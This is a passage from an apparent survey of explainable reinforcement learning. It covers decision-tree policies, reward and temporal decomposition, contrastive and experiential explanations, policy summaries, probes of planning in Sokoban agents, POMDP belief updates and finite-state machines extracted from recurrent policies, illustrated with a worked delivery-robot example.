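The more direct reply to the objection is to let the tree make the decisions. Its questions are then the real reasons for those decisions, and there is no separate network whose choices might differ from the tree's. Bastani and colleagues intended this use for VIPER, whose verified trees could replace the network. In the simplified Pong, they repaired the fault by adding one question to the top of the tree, and then proved that the controller never loses.

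Researchers can also skip the network and train a tree directly on the reward. This is difficult because neural networks learn through many small adjustments, while a tree's questions change in jumps. *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents DTPO, which trains trees with a version of policy-gradient training, a common way to train networks by making rewarded actions more likely. When a Q-learning network finds a good policy, VIPER's copy of it is often better than DTPO's tree. When Q-learning does badly, as in noughts and crosses against an opponent that plays at random, DTPO finds much better policies. In two environments, including one where the task is to balance a pole on a cart, a tree did better than the neural networks.

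The loss in performance thus depends heavily on the task. Bastani and colleagues' three-node tree balanced the pole perfectly. The size limit matters more on the small grid worlds in *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*. In one of them, raising the depth of VIPER's trees from 5 to 8 increased the average reward from 0.456 to 0.801. The same paper reports that trees produced by SYMPOL, its own method for optimising trees directly, outperform the distilled ones. *Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (2025) also notes that VIPER performs much worse than an alternative approach when the trees have to be small.

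Estimates of the performance lost by making a policy readable also vary between studies. For pole balancing, *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* reports an average reward for VIPER of 457 at depth 5 and 480 at depth 8, while another group reported 367 for the same method. The paper suggests that chance and differences in evaluation may explain such gaps. Because results for one method can differ by more than 100 points on one of the easiest tasks, a single comparison is weak evidence of how much performance is lost.

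## Long horizons: expected consequences and selected moments

Even a decision tree that controls an agent directly refers only to what the agent observes at that moment. The rule "at the junction, turn into the short corridor" does not mention that the corridor leads to the office, saves two steps and is sometimes blocked by chairs. Saliency maps may show what the turn depended on, but they also leave out its purpose.

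Research on single actions has concentrated on the present observation. Saulières counts 54 works that explain an action by the features behind it, and about 30 that explain it by its expected outcomes. The action value is a starting point for the second kind of explanation because it adds up the rewards the agent can expect. But the sum doesn't show the individual rewards, and two actions can have almost the same value for entirely different reasons.

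### Splitting a value by source of reward

A reward is often a sum itself, such as a bonus for arriving and a charge for each step. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, so the action value splits in the same way:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₖ(s, a)

Each term is the expected return from one source of reward, and all the terms refer to the same policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) credits Juozapaitis and colleagues with proposing in 2019 to use these terms as an explanation, under the name *reward decomposition*.

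For the delivery robot, it helps to separate the steps of a clear run from the extra steps of a detour. A blockage adds 8 steps on 20% of runs, so the expected number of extra steps per run is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6.

| Source of reward | Short corridor | Long corridor | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | +10 | +10 | 0 |
| Ordinary travel | −4 | −6 | +2 |
| Expected detours | −1.6 | 0 | −1.6 |
| Total | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 |

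The short corridor gains 2 in ordinary travel and loses 1.6 in expected detours, so it is better by 0.4. An office worker can see from this that the choice allows for the chairs, and that moving them permanently would make the short route better still. The penalty for late deliveries would add a row with −0.6 for the short corridor, which reverses the choice.

However, somebody has to choose the rows. The robot's reward subtracts 1 for every step, whether or not it is part of a detour. A split into arrival and steps would be just as correct, but would show only that the short corridor takes 5.6 steps on average and the long one 6. Well-chosen rows can also expose faults. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) reports that in a strategy game, such rows revealed an agent's "paranoia" about penalties for attacking its own units.

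### Splitting a value by time

Reward decomposition does not show when a reward arrives. *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a drone that can fly up to a treasure chest worth 4 points or down past four coins worth 1 point each. With a discount factor of 0.95, going up has a value of 3.26 and going down 3.52. Both routes earn 4 points in total, and going down has the higher value only because the coins come sooner.

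Their method, *temporal reward decomposition*, keeps the expected reward of each coming step separate:

Q(s, a) = E[Rₜ₊₁] + γE[Rₜ₊₂] + γ²E[Rₜ₊₃] + … + (all later rewards)

For the drone, the terms are 0, 0.95, 0.90, 0.86 and 0.81 for going down, and 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.26 for going up. The network outputs all the terms, and the agent picks the action with the highest total, so the explanation uses the same numbers as the decision. Training encourages the network to make consistent predictions, so the reward it predicts for five steps ahead should match, after discounting, the reward it predicts one step later for four steps ahead.

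Nobody can recover the individual expected rewards from a Q-value, because many sequences of rewards have the same sum. Towers and colleagues therefore retrained existing Atari agents to output those rewards. The retrained agents scored slightly higher than the originals on all three games tested (399 against 387 on Breakout, for example), but trained about 10% more slowly. Strictly speaking, the method explains the retrained agent rather than the original.

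A Space Invaders agent with 40 separate terms predicted a reward every eight or nine steps. The next two rewards were sharp peaks, while the third and fourth were spread over several steps. In the submarine game Seaquest, doing nothing instead of firing delayed one predicted reward slightly and changed nothing after that, so the choice hardly mattered. Towers and colleagues also drew a separate saliency map for each future reward in Breakout. The ball dominated the map for the next step, and the bricks dominated the map for 40 steps ahead. They judged these maps by how well they matched human expectations, which is evidence only that the maps are plausible.

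Ruggeri and colleagues replace rewards with events that people can name. For each action, they estimate the probability that an event will happen at each coming step by learning the expected number of occurrences up to each horizon and subtracting each total from the next. For the delivery robot, the estimates would be an 80% chance of arriving at step 4 and a 20% chance at step 12 by the short corridor, and certain arrival at step 6 by the long one.

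The test case is a simulated taxi that uses one unit of fuel per move and has a 10% chance of getting stuck in traffic each time. Starting with 10 units, the taxi would probably collect its passenger at step 4 or 5 and drop them off at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first and not reach the passenger until about step 18. The charts showed this threshold, where a one-unit difference in fuel led to a very different journey. In another state, the best move carried about an even chance of running out of fuel at step 6, but the alternative had a comparable risk and a longer route.

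The predictions were accurate on average, with mean squared errors below 0.001 when compared with exact calculations, but some were much less accurate. Depending on the event, the largest error in a single probability was between 0.12 and 0.28 for actions that the policy chose and between 0.21 and 0.78 for actions it rejected. Any comparison with a rejected action therefore depends on the less reliable estimates for rejected actions.

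Two actions can also have the same expected total reward but lead to different states. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) maps the states that an agent can expect to visit after each action. In one taxi example, the maps for the best and second-best actions showed two different but equally good routes, which the Q-values could not have shown.

### "Why this and not that?"

Most of these examples compare two actions. A *contrastive explanation* answers "why this and not that?" by showing how what happened (the *fact*) differs from an alternative the person has in mind (the *foil*). For the delivery robot, the fact is the short corridor, the foil is the long one, and the explanation is that the short corridor saves 2 and loses 1.6.

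A *counterfactual state* shows what would have had to be different about the situation for the agent to act otherwise. A robot that plans from a map, for example, would have acted differently if the long corridor had been 5 steps long. A contrastive explanation instead compares two actions in the same situation.

Counterfactual states are difficult to construct from images. Saulières found only five works that try, three of which use a neural network to generate the altered image. One such network, meant to show when a Ms Pac-Man agent would have moved left instead of right, generated a maze without Ms Pac-Man. Terminology also varies. Saulières classes methods that compare two courses of action as "counterfactual sequences", because one of the courses never happened.

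van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, developed such a method for questions about whole routes. Their agent crosses a grid with a forest, traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right, instead of going right until it hits a wall and then up. The method turns that suggestion into a policy of its own:

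Q_foil(s, a) = Q(s, a) + Q_user(s, a)

Q represents the values the agent has learned, and Q_user adds just enough value to the suggested actions for the agent to choose them. This addition is multiplied by exp(−(d/σ)²), where d is the distance from the current state and σ sets how far the suggestion reaches. At a distance of 3σ the addition is almost zero, and the agent returns to its usual behaviour. The foil is therefore what this agent would do if it took the advice, including any corrections it would make later.

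A model of the environment then simulates both policies for a number of steps. Separate classifiers translate the states and actions into concepts such as "next to the forest" or "in a trap", and the explanation lists only the consequences that the two policies do not share. If both lead past the forest but only one leads to the monster, the explanation leaves out the forest.

The method usually follows the most likely course of events, and Ruggeri and colleagues object that this can ignore a large share of what may happen. In the delivery robot example, if blockages rose to 30% of runs, the short corridor would be worth 3.6 and the robot would correctly take the long one. The most likely run through the short corridor would still be unblocked and take 4 steps. An explanation based on that run would compare 4 steps with 6 and make the right choice look like a mistake.

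Van der Waa and colleagues ran a pilot study with 82 participants, who favoured explanations of the policy over explanations of a single action. The study did not test whether the explanations helped anyone predict the agent's actions. The researchers noted that the best next move in their grid was mostly obvious, which may have made an explanation of it seem trivial.

### Experiential explanations

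Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, start from a robot that takes a longer way round because the direct route passes a staircase. Its Q-values contain the effect of the stairs but no longer any mention of them. To restore this information, they train an additional model, an *influence predictor*, for each source of reward i while the agent learns:

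Uᵢ(s, a) = |rᵢ| + γ max Uᵢ(s′, a′)

Here |rᵢ| is the absolute value of the reward from that source, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. Because of the maximum, the predictor for stairs estimates what an agent would collect if it headed for the stairs, so it measures how close the danger is, not how likely the robot is to fall. In the grid world γ was 0.5, so a penalty of 1 counts as 1 for the step that incurs it, 0.5 one step earlier and 0.25 the step before that. Unlike the parts in a reward decomposition, these values need not add up to Q.

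When a user suggests another action, the system simulates both routes, averages each influence along each route and states the difference in a sentence, such as "going up feels safer". In the user study, 81 people watched an agent choose between going up and going down to reach a green square. Some coloured shapes were dangerous, but participants did not know which. The researchers chose which shapes were dangerous after the first guess, so that everyone guessed wrong. Participants then saw one type of explanation, or only the correct answer, and predicted two further episodes.

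Of those who received experiential explanations, 85.7% got both predictions right. The figures were 66.7% for a comparison of average Q-values, 63.2% for a heatmap of the agent's values and 55% for no explanation. With only about 20 people per group, the difference from no explanation was statistically significant, but the differences from the other two explanations were not.

The explanations also differed in content, which complicates the comparison. The sentences named the dangerous objects, for instance "dangerous blue obstacles", which was what participants needed to know. The Q-value explanation gave two averages, such as 9.85 and 9.69. The study is reasonable evidence that naming the source of a danger helps people predict an agent that avoids it, but weaker evidence for influence predictors themselves, since a simple list of rewards might have helped just as much.

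Alabdulkarim and colleagues also checked how well the predictors matched the policy. Subtracting negative influences from positive ones correctly identified the agent's action in 72% of cases, and in 83% of cases where at least one influence was fairly strong. In Crafter, a Minecraft-style survival game, they trained 15 predictors for an agent that digs for a diamond. The combined values were within about 3% of the agent's own estimates on average over nine runs. Each influence rose until the agent reached the corresponding subgoal, then fell. These checks did not involve human participants.

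### Showing people selected moments

Explaining a whole policy one decision at a time would take too long. A *policy summary* instead shows a few short recordings of the agent acting, and the difficulty is choosing which ones to show. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) defines a policy summary as a set of k trajectories, each with a fixed number of consecutive states and actions.

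HIGHLIGHTS, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018, chooses by how much is at stake. *From Actions to Words* (2025) gives the importance of a state as the gap between the best and worst action values:

I(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) − minₐ Q(s, a)

As the agent plays, the program keeps a summary of the most important states so far, each with the moments around it. When a more important state appears, it replaces the least important one in the summary. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV instead compares the new state with the most similar one in the summary, so that the summary does not consist of near-copies.

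If the agent always takes the action it values most, this gap equals VIPER's weight for training examples, so the junction again scores 0.4 and the top of the staircase scores 25. A five-clip summary could easily show the robot avoiding the stairs in every clip and omit the turn that people in the corridor ask about.

The gap also comes from the agent's own estimates, which may be wrong. If the robot has never learned that wet floors are slippery, it might value driving across a puddle at 5.0 and going round it at 4.8, although driving across would end in a fall worth −20. The importance of that state would be 0.2, so the summary would leave out the place where the robot is about to fail.

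*I Don't Think So* (2021) describes a related weakness. Two agents may agree about which states are important and act alike in them, so their summaries look similar even if one agent is far better overall. The paper proposes showing the states where the two agents disagree about what to do.

In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) gave 13 graduate students a debugging task that a summary was poorly suited to. A simulated car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen, then began trying to hit other vehicles. The students had to identify the trigger. Five could watch 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The other eight used ASQ-IT, which lets people search the recordings by how a clip starts, continues or ends. For example, they could search for clips that start with the car in lane 2, above another car.

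Students who used the HIGHLIGHTS summary complained that it favoured moments just before crashes and often left out the event that triggered the bad driving. The gap in value is large when a crash is near, but the trigger may come earlier, when little seems to be at stake. Four of the eight ASQ-IT users named the exact trigger, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users.

The groups were too small for a statistical test. The summary group had begun better, with four of its five members suggesting the right trigger after two example videos, compared with two of the eight in the other group. Three of those four later switched to a vaguer answer. The summary seems to have been inadequate mainly when participants wanted to check an idea, because they could not ask for the clips that would have confirmed it or ruled it out.

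### Does the agent look ahead at all?

An action value estimates future reward, but an agent can use one without predicting what will happen. The delivery robot's 4.4 may be an average of past runs. Agents that learn values or policies without an explicit model of the environment are called *model-free*, and many of the agents in this research are model-free. Explanations based on consequences describe where such an agent's actions lead, but they don't show whether anything inside the agent represents those consequences.

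The best evidence so far comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid. The player cannot pull, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a model-free network that plays Sokoban well. They set three conditions for calling the network a planner: it must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

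They first looked for the direction from which the player would next enter each square and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it, with "never" as a possible answer for both. They trained simple linear classifiers, or *probes*, to read this information from the network's memory. Each probe used only the 32 numbers stored for one square, yet it did far better than a probe given the original board. The decoded directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, although some had gaps.

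The paths also changed as the network computed. It appeared to extend them forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and to abandon routes that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the player stand still for five steps, which gave the network 15 extra rounds of computation, the decoded plans predicted the player's later actions better. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans consists mainly of such examples, so it is weaker than the evidence that the network has plans.

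A probe can find information that a network never uses. To rule this out, Bush and colleagues edited the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route. On the squares of the short route, they added the probe's pattern for "never", and at the start of the long route, they added its pattern for the correct direction. An edit succeeded if the network then solved the level by the long route, which it would not normally take. For comparison, they added random patterns of similar size.

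| Layer edited | Player takes the long route | Same, random pattern | Box takes the long route | Same, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The edits to the player's path are convincing in every layer, but the edits to the box's path are less convincing in the first layer, where random patterns worked almost a third of the time. The directional edit covered only the start of the long route, so the network had to compute the rest itself, as one would expect if the edit had changed a plan and not just the next move.

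In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) also found a plan that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced them. The player sometimes paced in circles at the start of a level, which gave the network more time to compute. Since that was the only benefit, the purpose of the pacing can't be explained in terms of boxes and targets alone.

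The later paper *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) identifies the parts of the network's memory that store future pushes in each direction, and the connections that extend a path from one square to the next. These connections encode how each move changes a position, so the network has learned part of a model of its environment without being given one. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) breaks the Sokoban findings down into separate tests, such as whether a representation predicts several steps ahead and whether the agent revises an inferior plan, and an agent could pass one but fail another.

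Sokoban is a favourable case because the network's memory has the same 8 × 8 layout as the board, which makes a plan easy to store and find. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a simplified Pac-Man game and in a Sokoban network of a different design, but they leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

### Speaking of an agent's intentions

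Many explanations describe agents as though they had aims and feelings. In one experiential explanation, the robot says that it fears falling down the stairs. Ruggeri and colleagues write that their taxi "prioritizes refueling" when it starts with 9 units of fuel. But the taxi learned by Q-learning, which assigns a single number to each action in each state, and a separate model produced the charts of future events. The charts describe what will probably happen under the policy, so they are not evidence that the taxi represents a petrol station eight moves away.

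"From here it will probably refuel before it collects the passenger" is only a prediction, which anyone can check by running the taxi many times. "It is going that way in order to refuel" also implies that the agent represents refuelling before it moves, and that this representation affects where it goes. The Sokoban experiments show how to test such a claim by decoding the plan, changing it and seeing whether the behaviour changes to match. For agents that nobody has examined in this way, the prediction is the accurate wording, and it tells an office worker or a passenger nearly everything they need.

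Even a system that does plan may change its plan as it acts. The Sokoban network sometimes reassigned boxes to different targets during the first few steps of a level, so a correct report of its plan at step 1 could be wrong by step 4.

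## Partial observability: explaining decisions that rest on memory and belief

The Sokoban network receives the whole board as input, so researchers could compare its plan with the puzzle square by square. A delivery robot cannot see around the corner of a corridor, and its choice at the junction may depend on a sound it detected a minute earlier. A saliency map of its camera image would not show that influence.

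### Hidden states and the belief update

A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent receives observations instead of the state itself. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, define it by eight parts, which in the notation used here are:

M = (S, A, Z, p₀, T, R, O, γ)

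S, A, T, R and γ have the same meaning as in an MDP. Z is the set of possible observations, O(o | s) is the probability of observing o in state s, and p₀ gives the probability of each starting state. The agent's *history* is everything it has observed and done so far, and its belief b(s) is the probability of state s given that history. After action a and a new observation o′, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

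b′(s′) = O(o′ | s′) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / N

Dividing by N, the sum of the numerator over all states s′, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum over s predicts how the state may have changed since the last step, and the factor O(o′ | s′) then corrects this prediction using the observation. Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, warn that skipping the prediction gives a wrong belief whenever the state can change, a mistake they made in an earlier version of their algorithm.

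Suppose the delivery robot has a microphone and hears a scraping noise while it waits at the loading bay. Such a noise has probability 0.6 if the short corridor is blocked and 0.2 if it is clear. The corridor does not change during the run, so the prediction leaves the initial belief in a blockage at 0.20, and the correction gives:

b(blocked) = (0.6 × 0.20) / (0.6 × 0.20 + 0.2 × 0.80) = 0.12 / 0.28 ≈ 0.43

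At belief b, the short corridor has an expected value of 6 − 8b. The long corridor becomes the better choice when b passes 0.25, and 0.43 is well above that. The last row of the table assumes that the robot listens twice and that the two results are independent.

| What the robot heard | Belief in a blockage | Value of short | Value of long | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it has no microphone | 0.20 | 4.4 | 4.0 | Short |
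| Noise | 0.43 | 2.6 | 4.0 | Long |
| Silence | 0.11 | 5.1 | 4.0 | Short |
| Noise, then silence | 0.27 | 3.8 | 4.0 | Long |

The camera shows the same junction in every row. In the last row, the robot's latest evidence favours the short corridor, but it is too weak to cancel the earlier noise.

Some actions make sense only in light of what the agent believes. Noise occurs on 28% of runs, so a robot that listens once earns 0.28 × 4.0 + 0.72 × 5.1 ≈ 4.8 on average, which is 0.4 more than the 4.4 earned by a robot without a microphone. If the robot had to stop for one step to listen, it would lose 1 to gain 0.4, so driving on would be better. A robot with more to lose in the short corridor might well stop to listen, and someone watching would see it standing still for no visible reason.

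The belief is a *sufficient statistic*, which means that an optimal agent needs nothing else from its history. This is convenient for explanation because 0.43 can stand in for everything the robot has heard, but nobody can tell from that number alone where it came from.

### What the agent observed, inferred and remembered

If chairs scrape across the floor and the robot takes the short corridor anyway, the microphone may have missed the noise. It may also have picked up the noise, but the robot's observation model gives scraping the same probability in both cases, so the belief stayed at 0.20. Or the belief may have risen to 0.43 at the loading bay and been lost from the robot's memory by the junction. The view and the action are the same each time, but an engineer would have to repair the microphone in the first case, the observation model in the second and the memory in the third. An explanation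 may therefore have to report what the agent observed, what it inferred and what it still had in memory when it acted.

The policy may also have made a bad choice from a correct belief. Gupta, Crowe and colleagues (2026), in *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability*, describe a major advantage of calculating beliefs explicitly, which is that investigators can tell after a failure whether the belief did not match reality or the policy chose badly. Investigators still need to allow for bad luck. A blocked corridor is silent 40% of the time, so a robot that hears nothing and gets stuck had the right belief for its evidence.

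A different problem arises when the user knows something the agent does not. An office worker who has just put the chairs away knows that the short corridor is clear and worth 6, but sees the robot choose the long one, worth 4. It would be false to explain that the short corridor is blocked, but true to explain that the robot heard a noise and puts the chance of a blockage at 43%, which also tells the worker what the robot is missing.

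Knowing the hidden state can also distort judgements of an agent's belief. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an object hidden under one of four cups. The agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it, so the correct belief is "cup 2 or cup 4". An automated judge given the object's location, cup 4, scores this belief one half because only one of the two named cups is right. An agent that guesses cup 4 alone gets full marks. Sin and colleagues instead compare beliefs with the exact posterior, the probabilities that the evidence supports, which their simulator can calculate at every step. A person who judges the robot after finding the chairs can make the same mistake.

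### Sentences drawn from the model

Designers who have written down the POMDP can take explanations directly from its parts. Saulières describes an early method by Wang and colleagues (2016) that fills sentence templates with elements of the POMDP. For the delivery robot, such templates might produce the following sentences.

| Part of the POMDP | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Observation | The robot heard scraping at the loading bay. |
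| Observation probabilities | Scraping is three times as likely when the short corridor is blocked. |
| Belief | The chance of a blockage is now 43%. |
| Transitions | A blocked corridor takes 12 steps instead of 4. |
| Reward | Every step costs 1. |

An engineer could reconstruct the choice from these sentences and the length of the other route. Someone waiting for a parcel probably wants only the first and third, so the designers still have to decide which sentences to show. Saulières also mentions work by Neerincx and colleagues (2018) on explanations in terms of an agent's beliefs and goals.

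The sentences are faithful only if the policy uses the belief they describe. When a neural network chooses the corridor directly from raw sound, the same templates describe the designers' model of the building, which may have little to do with how the network chooses.

Chattopadhayay and Halder remove part of this doubt for agents controlled by a language model. A separate module, the Belief-State Engine, calculates the belief and passes it to the language model instead of the log of past actions and observations. An operator can then read the same probabilities the model received. A language model given the log may react differently to two logs that support the same belief, for instance because the events are in a different order.

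The module improved the agent's return, the accuracy of its probabilities and the consistency of its decisions in a simulated computer-network attack and in Tiger, a textbook problem in which an agent listens at two doors to find out which one hides a tiger. Nobody measured whether operators understood the agent better. The module needs a POMDP with a finite list of hidden states, and it does not show how the language model uses the belief to choose an action.

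### Turning a network's memory into a finite-state machine

Many trained agents use a *recurrent neural network* rather than a written model and an explicit belief. The network keeps a vector of numbers as its memory and updates it with every observation. *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Koul, Fern and Greydanus, 2018) examined Atari agents whose memory consisted of 32 numbers with no predefined meaning.

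Koul and colleagues convert such a network into a *Moore machine*. This is a diagram with a finite number of states, each labelled with an action, in which every observation leads from one state to the next. The conversion works as follows:

1. Run the trained network and record its memory vectors, along with the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two *autoencoders*, networks that compress their input and then restore it, one for the memory and one for the features. Each unit of the compressed code can only be −1, 0 or +1.
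3. Insert both autoencoders into the original network, so that everything it remembers and observes passes through the codes. If performance drops, train the combined network to match the original's action probabilities.
4. Run the combined network and list all the codes that occur and all the transitions between them.
5. Merge states with a standard algorithm that finds the smallest machine with the same behaviour.

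Sixty-four such units allow 3^64 different codes, about 3 × 10^30, but the Pong agent's memory took on fewer than 400 of them. The machine comes from codes inside the network, unlike a decision tree distilled from an agent's choices.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on artificial tasks for which they knew the correct machine. At every step, the agent has to identify which of four hidden modes the environment is in. In "Amnesia", the current observation is enough, so a good policy needs no memory. In "Blind", the observations contain no useful information, so the agent has to keep track of time. In "Tracker", the agent has to use the current observation and keep track of time.

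| Task | Memory states in the correct machine | Distinct observations |
|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | 10 | 4 |

In the Amnesia machine, the observation alone determines the next state. The Blind machine has only one observation symbol, so nothing the agent sees can affect the next state.

The method recovered the correct machine in 11 of 12 trials. In the remaining trial, the Tracker machine had 50 states instead of 10, although the policy was 98% accurate. In another test, on simple formal languages, one machine with 96% accuracy had 115 states where 4 would have been enough. Small errors in the codes can evidently add many unnecessary states, so a large machine does not prove that an agent remembers a lot.

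For Atari games, the correct machines were unknown. The ranges below cover four code sizes per game.

| Game | Score of the network | Score of the machine | States before merging | States after | Observations after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 | 21 | 373–383 | 3–4 | 10–12 |
| Freeway | 21 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bowling | 60 | 60 | 26–49 | 24–33 | 1 |
| Boxing | 100 | 97–100 | 1,173–2,621 | 13–14 | 79–119 |
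| Breakout | 773 | 377–423 | 1,583–1,898 | 8–11 | 27–30 |
| Space Invaders | 1,820 | 1,040–1,430 | 1,495–1,931 | 6–12 | 27–35 |

Koul and colleagues concluded that the Pong policy needs no memory, as in Amnesia, while the Freeway and Bowling policies ignore the screen, as in Blind. The Freeway agent moves up at every step. The Bowling agent carries out an opening sequence and then repeats a loop, which is hard to notice by watching it play.

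The machines for Breakout and Space Invaders scored well below the original networks, so they explain those networks poorly. In Breakout, the player has to press the fire button after clearing the first wall. The machine never does this and runs out of time because the autoencoders reproduced this rare situation badly.

### Two readings of Pong

Two of the three researchers later revisited the method with colleagues in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh, Koul et al., 2020). They found the smallest machines hard to interpret because the algorithm merges states to preserve behaviour, without regard to their meaning. In one Pong machine, for example, four frames that led into the same state showed quite different game situations.

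Danesh and colleagues therefore kept the large machine and simplified only the diagram. For example, they drew a chain of states without branches as a single arrow labelled with its length. This left the *decision points*, the states where the next step depends on the observation. A Pong machine with several hundred states had only one decision point, where the policy entered one of three loops of moves. The policy passed through this state once for every point played.

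To find out what determined the choice of loop, the researchers compared frames that led to different branches and highlighted the pixels responsible. The frames were almost identical, and the branch depended on a very slight difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. The highlighted pixels made this look like sensible play because they showed the ball and the tips of the paddles, but the policy still scored 21 when the researchers removed every branch but one. They compare it to a driver who chooses between two equally good routes by whether the temperature is an odd or an even number. The driver uses the temperature, but always taking the same route would work as well.

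The same pruning removed every decision point from the policies for all seven Atari games tested, with no loss of score. The Pong policy, which had seemed to use no memory in the earlier analysis, now appeared to be a fixed sequence of moves that needed no input from the screen.

These readings are compatible because the games were deterministic. If every frame appears at only one moment in the sequence, the frame and the time can each be worked out from the other, so either is enough to choose the next move. Extracting a machine from such a game shows what information would be sufficient, but not what the network relies on, and pruning the machine changes the policy.

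Observations matter more when a task involves chance. In the pole-balancing task CartPole, the pruned machine kept two decision points. One switches from pushing left to pushing right when the pole's velocity passes a threshold, which is easy to understand. In a simulated moon landing, 184 of 195 decision points remained after pruning in one machine and 230 of 249 in another, and Danesh and colleagues could not describe the whole policy concisely.

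With randomness added to the Atari games, the machines contained many states that different episodes did not share. The conversion may be too crude for such policies, or the networks may really store many separate sequences and follow whichever best fits the current observations. The experiments do not show which explanation is correct.

### Decision trees inside a controller

A finite-state machine can also be the policy itself. Some verification tools compute a *finite-state controller* directly from a POMDP. Each node contains a memoryless policy, and a transition function determines from the observations when to switch nodes. The node diagram may be small enough to read, but the tables that specify the policies and transitions are often too large.

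Azeem, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees*, replace these tables with decision trees. Each node gets one tree for its actions and one for its transitions, and the trees reproduce the controller exactly in every situation it can encounter. In one example, a mouse in a maze sees only the walls directly around it, so several places look the same. In the controller's first node, the mouse goes left at a certain kind of place. After it sees a particular landmark, the controller switches to the second node, and the mouse goes right at places that look identical.

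| Benchmark | Nodes in the controller | Action table, rows | Action trees, tree nodes | Transition table, rows | Transition trees, tree nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle (N = 6) | 7 | 22 | 9 | 24 | 9 |
| Refuel (N = 6) | 5 | 50 | 39 | 555 | 45 |
| Rocks (N = 4) | 52 | 627 | 740 | 22,634 | 3,578 |
| Avoid (N = 6) | 9 | 447 | 209 | 121,837 | 1,381 |
| Evade (N = 6) | 31 | 908 | 613 | 296,100 | 14,003 |

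On average over 11 benchmarks, the transition trees had 13.5 times fewer nodes than the tables had rows, and the action trees had 1.7 times fewer. On another 29 benchmarks, the factors were 5.5 and 1.7. But the trees for Evade still have 14,003 nodes, which is more than anyone will read, and the action trees for Rocks are larger than the table.

The trees were most useful in Refuel, where a rover has to cross a slippery 6 × 6 grid with 8 units of fuel. The first node sends it south, then east, then north until it hits a wall, then west until it hits another. Each move may slip and carry the rover two squares, so this circling, which looks pointless, gives it a chance to slide to a second fuel station near the middle. If it does not, the circle brings it back to the first station to refuel. Once the rover has refuelled at the second station, the controller switches to another node, which sends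 the rover towards the goal.

Azeem and colleagues admit that the trees did not provide this account, which they worked out by hand from the rules. They could not have done so from a table of 555 rows. They use tree size as a proxy for explainability and support it with their own case studies, but they did not test whether other people understand the trees. In a model of heart disease treatment, the choice between procedures is random at some nodes, and the researchers found these parts hard to interpret.

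### Is a learned memory a belief?

A controller's nodes record part of the past but give no probabilities. A recurrent network's memory may contain something closer to a belief. Researchers have tried to make this memory readable and to check whether it contains anything like a belief.

In *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, Nasir, James and colleagues (2026) train an agent to produce a short text from its memory at every step. The text gives the agent's position, its goal, its current subgoal, what it is carrying and whether its last action brought it closer to success. The agent sees only a small part of a grid and isn't told the goal or the rules, so it has to infer much of this information. The simulator supplies the correct text during training.

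The extra task helped the agent learn, and it did better than an otherwise identical agent on all the medium-difficulty tasks and 40% of the hard ones. The memory also made it easier to determine whether the target was visible and which stage of the task the agent had reached. Nasir and colleagues say the text describes what the agent believes. However, the agent chooses its actions from the memory and never reads the text. As with the Sokoban probes, a correct line about the subgoal therefore does not prove that the subgoal influenced the action. The experiments also did not include any users.

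*Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) proposes a more direct design, in which the policy receives an estimate μₜ and a measure of its uncertainty Σₜ instead of an opaque memory vector. Anyone who displays these numbers as a belief should first compare them with a correct belief, because an output labelled "uncertainty" may not measure it.

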